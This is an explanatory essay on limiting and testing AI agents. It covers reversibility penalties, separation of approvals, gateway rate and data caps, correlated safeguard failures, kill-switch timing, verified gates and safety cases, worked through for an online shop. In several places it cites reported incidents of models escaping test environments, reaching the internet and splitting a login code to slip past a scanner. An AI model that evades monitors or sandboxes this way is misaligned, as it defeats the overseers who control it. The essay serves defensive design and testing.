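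*Leave no Trace* (2017), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, trains an agent both to do a task and to return to its starting state. Q_reset(s, a) estimates how well the agent could return after taking action a in state s. If this estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back while it still can.

All three methods give the agent preferences rather than hard limits. A large enough reward outweighs a penalty, as the vase example shows. The estimates R and Q can also be wrong, especially in situations unlike those in training, and further training can change them. A separate program could enforce the Q_min check, which would make the threshold harder for the agent to bypass, but the estimate would still depend on what the agent had learned.

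Preferences are still worth having. An agent that avoids breaking things causes fewer accidents and makes fewer requests that a reviewer has to read.

### When waiting pays

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build in a natural valley. They showed that putting off an action that cannot be undone has a value of its own if the decision-maker may learn something in the meantime.

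Suppose an agent proposes to erase a firm's old records. Keeping them costs $10,000 a year for two years. There is a 30% chance that the firm will need them for a lawsuit in the second year, and not having them then would cost $50,000. The firm will know by the end of the first year whether there will be a lawsuit.

| Choice | Expected gain compared with keeping the records for both years |
|---|---|
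| Erase now | $20,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = $5,000 |
| Wait a year, then erase only if there is no lawsuit | 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000 |

If the firm could learn nothing during the year, its best choice would be to erase the records now. Because it will learn about the lawsuit, waiting is better by $2,000. With these costs, the prospect of learning changes the decision when the chance of a lawsuit is between 25% and 40%. Below 25%, the firm should erase the records at once, and above 40% it should keep them for now even if it would learn nothing.

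This argument supports delays before permanent actions, but it assumes that waiting keeps both options open, which isn't always true.

Suppose a monitor reports that an intruder may be copying the firm's customer data, and there is a 30% chance that the report is right. Disconnecting the server now costs $10,000 in lost sales. If the firm waits for confirmation and the intruder is real, it loses data worth $50,000 and still has to disconnect the server, for a total of $60,000. Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × $60,000 = $18,000 on average, which is more than $10,000, so the firm should disconnect at once.

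When an intruder is copying data from a server, inaction is irreversible because nobody can retrieve the copied data. A control that blocks every unapproved action would make the loss worse. Operators can prepare by approving a few easily reversed emergency steps in advance. For example, disconnecting the server stops the copying as effectively as erasing the server would, and staff can reconnect it later.

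### Splitting the power to act

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that no single opaque point in a system should be able to release irreversible power. Their "boundary stabilization theorem" is supposed to show that people stay in control if three conditions always hold:

- AI has no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse.
- AI has no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, power grids or large computing clusters.
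- AI's authority to expand its own powers grows no faster than a small rate ε, unless outsiders approve.

The theorem compares the "control mass" of decision-makers. Control mass is the number of decisions each one makes in a given time, multiplied by the decisions' average impact, their reach and the share that take effect without substantive outside reversal. Shu and Wei conclude that every AI system's control mass stays below that of the most powerful human institution.

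The conclusion doesn't follow from the conditions. Suppose an AI makes a million small, reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and a company's board makes ten with an impact of 1,000 each. If reach and the share of decisions that take effect are the same for both, the AI's control mass is 1,000,000 and the board's is 10,000. All three conditions can still hold, because they limit the AI but do not guarantee any minimum of human control.

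The proof avoids this problem by considering only the areas named in the conditions. But the first two conditions already exclude AI from irreversible decisions and critical resources, so in those areas the theorem mostly repeats its assumptions. The condition on expansion limits only how fast AI's authority grows, so an AI that gained one permission a month would have 120 more after ten years.

The theorem also doesn't show that splitting authority makes a system safer, since one person with sole power over every irreversible decision would satisfy all three conditions. Shu and Wei offer no data. Their conditions also depend on someone correctly listing the irreversible decisions, and Waghmare and Sufi faced the same problem with tools.

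A simpler result in the paper is sound. If each action has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in 10,000, an agent that takes 100 such actions a day has a 63% chance of causing a loss within 100 days. At one action a day, the chance over the same period is about 1%. Even a very reliable agent should therefore have few opportunities to do permanent damage.

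Splitting authority between two reviewers can make it much less likely that a dangerous request is approved. If each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could stay close to 5%. Two copies of one model are a poor pair of reviewers because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents may also cooperate, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

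A firm can use ordinary permissions to split the authority to delete data. It can let the agent mark records for deletion but allow only a separate service to erase them, after two people approve. Other staff can hold the only login for the backups. The agent, or anyone who takes it over, would then need help from several people to destroy both the records and their backups.

Every extra approver can delay or block an action, which is dangerous in an emergency. A firm can reduce this risk by letting one person disconnect a server but requiring two to erase it.

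## How would the limits be combined for one agent, and how would they be tested?

An agent that looks after a whole computer system can make many kinds of mistakes, so its operator needs several limits that work together. A rule that lets one person disconnect a server but requires two to erase it guards against only one kind.

Suppose an online shop has 40 rented servers and a 100-gigabyte database of customers and orders. An agent installs updates, restarts crashed servers and speeds up slow database queries. It could harm the shop in five main ways:

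- It could erase or corrupt the database.
- It could send customers' data to an outsider.
- It could stop so many servers that nobody can place an order.
- It could run up a large bill for tokens or rented machines.
- It could create logins or copies of itself that the shop's limits do not cover.

The agent has no passwords for the servers or the database. It sends every request to a gateway, a small computer in the shop's office. The gateway holds the passwords, checks each request and carries it out if the rules allow. The agent's prompts to the company that supplies the model also pass through the gateway.

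### Six limits and their numbers

Several of the numbers depend on how fast the shop can respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an example from September 2026, in which a model in training reached the internet through an error in the settings of DNS, the internet's address directory. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The shop assumes it can stop its agent within 20 minutes of the first harmful action, which is ambitious for a small firm.

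| Limit | Number | Reason for the number | Grade of hardness | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task budget | 5 million tokens per job, 100 million per day, 5 extra servers | About 20 jobs a day, each up to an hour's work for a person | Separate software | Any short harmful action |
| Action rate | Bucket of 10 permits, refilled by one a minute; changing a server takes 5 | At most 6 servers changed in 20 minutes | Separate software | One change that affects every server |
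| Outbound data | 1 megabit per second, 1 gigabyte per day | A full day's prompts take about 400 megabytes | Separate software | Passwords and other small secrets |
| Approvals | 10 per day | 5 minutes each, so 50 minutes of one person's day | Separate software and a person | A dangerous request that the person approves |
| Backups | Nightly copies locked for 30 days, and a log of changes copied every hour | At most an hour of orders lost | Separate software | Leaked data, and errors that go unnoticed for a month |
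| Cut-off | No new action 60 seconds after the order | At most one new permit arrives in that time | Separate device | Programs the agent has already started |

The model's supplier enforces the token budget, and the cloud company enforces the quota on extra servers. The gateway enforces the action rate and the cap on data. In 20 minutes, the agent can use up to 30 permits (10 from a full bucket and 20 new ones), which is enough to change 6 servers. The shop can still serve its customers with the other 34.

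At 1 megabit per second, the agent could send out 150 megabytes in those 20 minutes. That is only 0.15% of the database, but still 150,000 records at a kilobyte each. If nobody noticed, stealing the whole database would take 100 days under the daily cap. The cap does not cover the shop's web servers, which have to send pages to customers, so an agent that can change a web server might make it publish the data. The web servers' own login should therefore let them read only one customer's records at a time.

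The agent needs approval to delete data, change permissions, contact a new outside address or make any change that affects more than six servers. A request lapses if nobody confirms it. The backups are kept in a separate account that neither the agent nor the gateway can access.

Anyone in the office can cut the agent off by unplugging the gateway. An engineer at home has to log in to do it, so at night the cut-off is only as hard to bypass as a limit enforced by separate software.

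### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

Three safeguards make it hard to steal the whole database. The gateway connects only to approved addresses, it caps outbound data, and a monitor raises an alarm about unusual traffic. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time when the shop needs it, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause alone has a probability of 1%, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then:

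0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%

This is more than ten times the first figure. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the higher figure only to about 1.0%, but halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower it to about 0.6%. The shop therefore gains more from separating its safeguards than from adding another.

The limits in the example probably share several causes of failure. Anyone with the gateway's administrator account can remove the address list, the data cap, the limit on the action rate and the need for approval. If all four settings are in one configuration file, a single typing error can switch them off. The permits, daily budgets and backup locks all depend on clocks, so they could all fail if they took the time from a server that the agent maintains. If the same engineer approves requests and answers alarms, fatigue will make that engineer worse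 at both.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a similar weakness in its own design. Four gates check an agent's request, and any of them can block it, but all four rely on one central program, the kernel. If someone took over the kernel and made it allow everything, all four gates would let the request through. A signed log would let outsiders detect the wrong decisions afterwards, but it would not prevent them.

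Counting every limit also exaggerates the protection, because most limits do nothing against a given harm. Only the approvals and the backups protect the shop from a single command that deletes the database. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent, or about 1.8% of the time if a tenth of their failures share a cause. Multiplying 10% failure rates for all six limits would understate the risk as one in a million.

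A failure rate measured on single attempts is also of little use if the agent keeps trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its test environment and found one. On another task, a scanner blocked the model for using a login code. The model then split the code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole code never appeared in what the scanner checked.

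The shop can reduce the shared causes by giving the backup account to someone who has no access to the gateway, and by having the monitor read the cloud company's records as well as the gateway's. OpenAI made similar changes after the Hugging Face attack. It removed potentially vulnerable services that several systems shared and cut back permanent access rights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

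### Exceeding each limit on purpose

If a test asks the agent to misbehave and the model refuses, the tester learns nothing about the limit. Fokou therefore sends forbidden requests directly to the boundary, a method he calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation. In its default setting, his checker blocked 277 of 280 requests (98.9%). A stricter setting blocked all of them.

The shop can test its own limits in the same way, on a copy of the system with invented customers:

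| Test | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|
| Start a job that never ends | The job stops at 5 million tokens |
| Order changes to 30 servers at once, from two copies of the agent | Two changes go through and the rest wait |
| Send 200 megabytes of dummy data to an approved address | The transfer would take 27 minutes, and the alarm goes off sooner |
| Change a request after someone has approved it | The gateway rejects it |
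| Submit an eleventh request for approval | It waits until the next day |
| Try to delete a locked backup with every login the agent can reach | Every attempt fails |

The tester should also try sequences of permitted steps, such as emptying the customer table one row at a time. The rate limit slows this down but does not prevent it, so the monitor has to detect the pattern.

OpenAI tested its new monitor for long-running models by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught many more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. The same command could have stopped all sales if the model had run it on the shop's database server.

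Larger companies can also test these limits by having AI attack them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their test environments and contact agents they should be isolated from.

Tests have to continue after the system goes live. Dobrin and Chmiel moved their kernel from one programming language to another and compared the two versions before the switch. A daily check of the live system then found nine differences that the earlier comparison, which used only a sample of cases, had missed.

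The interval between tests determines how long a broken limit goes unnoticed. If a limit breaks about once a year and is tested monthly, it stays broken for half a month on average, or 4% of the time. Daily tests reduce that to 0.14%.

### Cutting contact, timing the stop and restoring the data

To check that the gateway fails closed, the tester unplugs the cable between the gateway and the agent, stops the program that counts permits, fills the gateway's disk and sends it garbled replies. After each fault, no change should reach a server. The shop's staff need their own way into the servers, with a login that the agent cannot access, because a gateway that fails closed also blocks urgent repairs.

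The next test measures how long a full stop takes, from the first harmful action to the last. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop a research job's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off-switch.

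The shop should therefore run the test without warning, for example at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Suppose the stop takes 50 minutes instead of the planned 20. The agent would then have 60 permits, enough to change 12 servers. The shop could pay for better night cover, or it could add a permit to the bucket only every two and a half minutes at night, which would bring the number of servers back to 6.

For the backup test, staff restore the database to a spare server, using only passwords they would still have if the main account were lost. They check that the most recent orders are there and record how long the restore took. If it took nine hours, the shop would lose nine hours of sales even though its data could be recovered.

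Finally, the tester looks for moments when stopping the agent would be dangerous. For example, the agent may have switched off a firewall, or moved half the orders to a new table while customers were still adding to the old one. The clearest way to find these moments is to run each routine job on the copy repeatedly, stopping the agent after a different step each time, so a job with 12 steps takes 12 runs.

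Some damage takes longer to appear. If the agent normally clears old log files, a disk may fill up a week after the agent stops, and the database may then reject new orders. The copy should therefore also run without the agent for a week or two.

For each dangerous state, the shop can give the gateway a short fixed routine that makes the system safe without the agent's help, such as switching the firewall back on. If the agent is stopped in one of these states, the gateway completes that routine and does nothing else.

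### What a verified gate proves

A proof can cover every case, including those that nobody tests. Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at ARYA Labs, the company behind the kernel, proved part of their design. The gate blocks an action if the kernel does not answer or if the gate cannot read or verify the answer. The agent also cannot start without the kernel.

The proof concerns a small function in the program that contacts the kernel. The function works like a circuit breaker, so it lets requests pass when "closed" and blocks them when "open", the reverse of what "fail closed" suggests. It opens after repeated failures, then waits before letting one trial request through to check whether the kernel is working again.

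The function has three inputs: the state of the breaker (closed, open or half-open), whether the waiting time is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. Of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, the function should refuse in four, the two where the breaker is open and the waiting time is not over, and the two where it is half-open with a trial under way. Kani, a tool that checks code for all possible inputs, confirmed that the function refuses in all four.

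Twelve cases are few enough to test one by one, and Dobrin and Chmiel do that too. The proof is still useful because it applies to the code the product runs, not to a simplified copy. But it assumes the three inputs are correct. Dobrin and Chmiel leave open whether an overloaded system could wrongly treat the kernel as reachable. They tested the signature checks, the log and the rules about what to allow, but did not prove them correct.

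A second proof, which covers a logical model of the gates, shows that a gate set to fail closed passes a request only if the kernel allowed it and the reply arrived without an error. The same analysis confirms that the gate can also be set to fail open, so anyone who can edit that setting can remove the protection without invalidating the proof.

Dobrin and Chmiel also tested the kernel against a program built to escape its controls. All 704 of the program's attempts to change protected parts of the system failed. If these had been a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the team chose the types of attack, assumed that the attacker could not read the operator's signing key, and had not yet brought in outside attackers.

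### Putting the limits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries developed the practice and that the debate about using it for frontier AI is still young. The template by Lee and colleagues has three types of claim that fit hard limits well:

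| Type of claim | Claim for the shop's agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access-limited | It cannot connect to outside addresses that are not on the list | Attempts from the agent's machine, all blocked |
| Tool-use limited | It can use only the commands that the gateway accepts | Requests for other commands, all rejected |
| Actuation-limited | It cannot operate physical equipment, including the gateway's power supply | A wiring check and a list of devices on the network |

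The template calls these claims control-based, because they depend on how people designed the system. It contrasts them with intrinsic claims, which depend on the model's inability or refusal to do something. But a filter on the agent's own computer also counts as control-based, so the label doesn't show whether the agent could remove the filter. A good safety case should also state the grade of hardness.

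The shop could connect the claims by arguing that several independent safeguards stand in the way of each harm, which the template calls a barrier argument. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases don't specify whether their evidence is independent. If the shop's case doesn't specify this, a reader can't tell whether the risk of losing its whole database to a thief is 0.1% or 1.1%. The shop should list every account, file, clock and person that two safeguards share.

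At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after the system went into use. The shop's case would be out of date as soon as the shop changed the model, added a command or raised a limit, so the shop should list these changes in advance and repeat the tests after each one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model. The guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' actions in write-once storage.

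Under one of the new guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August, staff had to pause an activity themselves unless they could confirm that the alert was a false alarm. The new guideline could still let a run continue if someone acknowledges the alert without investigating it.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI plans to review these documents. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and senior leaders, including the chief scientist, can each veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan to halt every affected run if a new problem undermines the argument. These checks are worth copying, but the people with a veto all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. That is also a shared cause, and the shop would have the same problem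 if its sales director approved its safety case.

### The cost in usefulness and the pressure to loosen limits

The shop's limits would have little effect on an ordinary day but would slow the agent more in an emergency. Updating all 40 servers takes 200 permits. With 10 in the bucket, the agent would need 190 minutes for a job it might otherwise finish in a few. If the update closed a security hole that attackers were already using, the delay could be harmful. The shop could use one of its ten daily approvals to let the agent update every server in quick stages.

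OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The stricter security rules for its research systems also caused significant costs and delays. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It says its new requirements slow down its releases.

Such drawbacks create pressure to loosen limits. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. This is evidence of pressure, but not evidence that OpenAI loosened its limits in response.

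OpenAI first made the monitor for its long-running models deliberately cautious, then adjusted it. OpenAI says the monitor now interrupts users less often without reducing their protection. This may well be true, since removing false alarms doesn't make users less safe, but only repeating the original tests could confirm it, and OpenAI has not published results from a repeat.

Small increases in a limit can add up to a large one that nobody decided on. If the shop raised the limit on its action rate by 20% every three months, the limit would double within a year. To guard against this, the shop can require two people to raise a limit but only one to lower it, and make every exception expire after a day. If a manager raises the limit for a holiday sale and forgets about it, the old limit then returns automatically.
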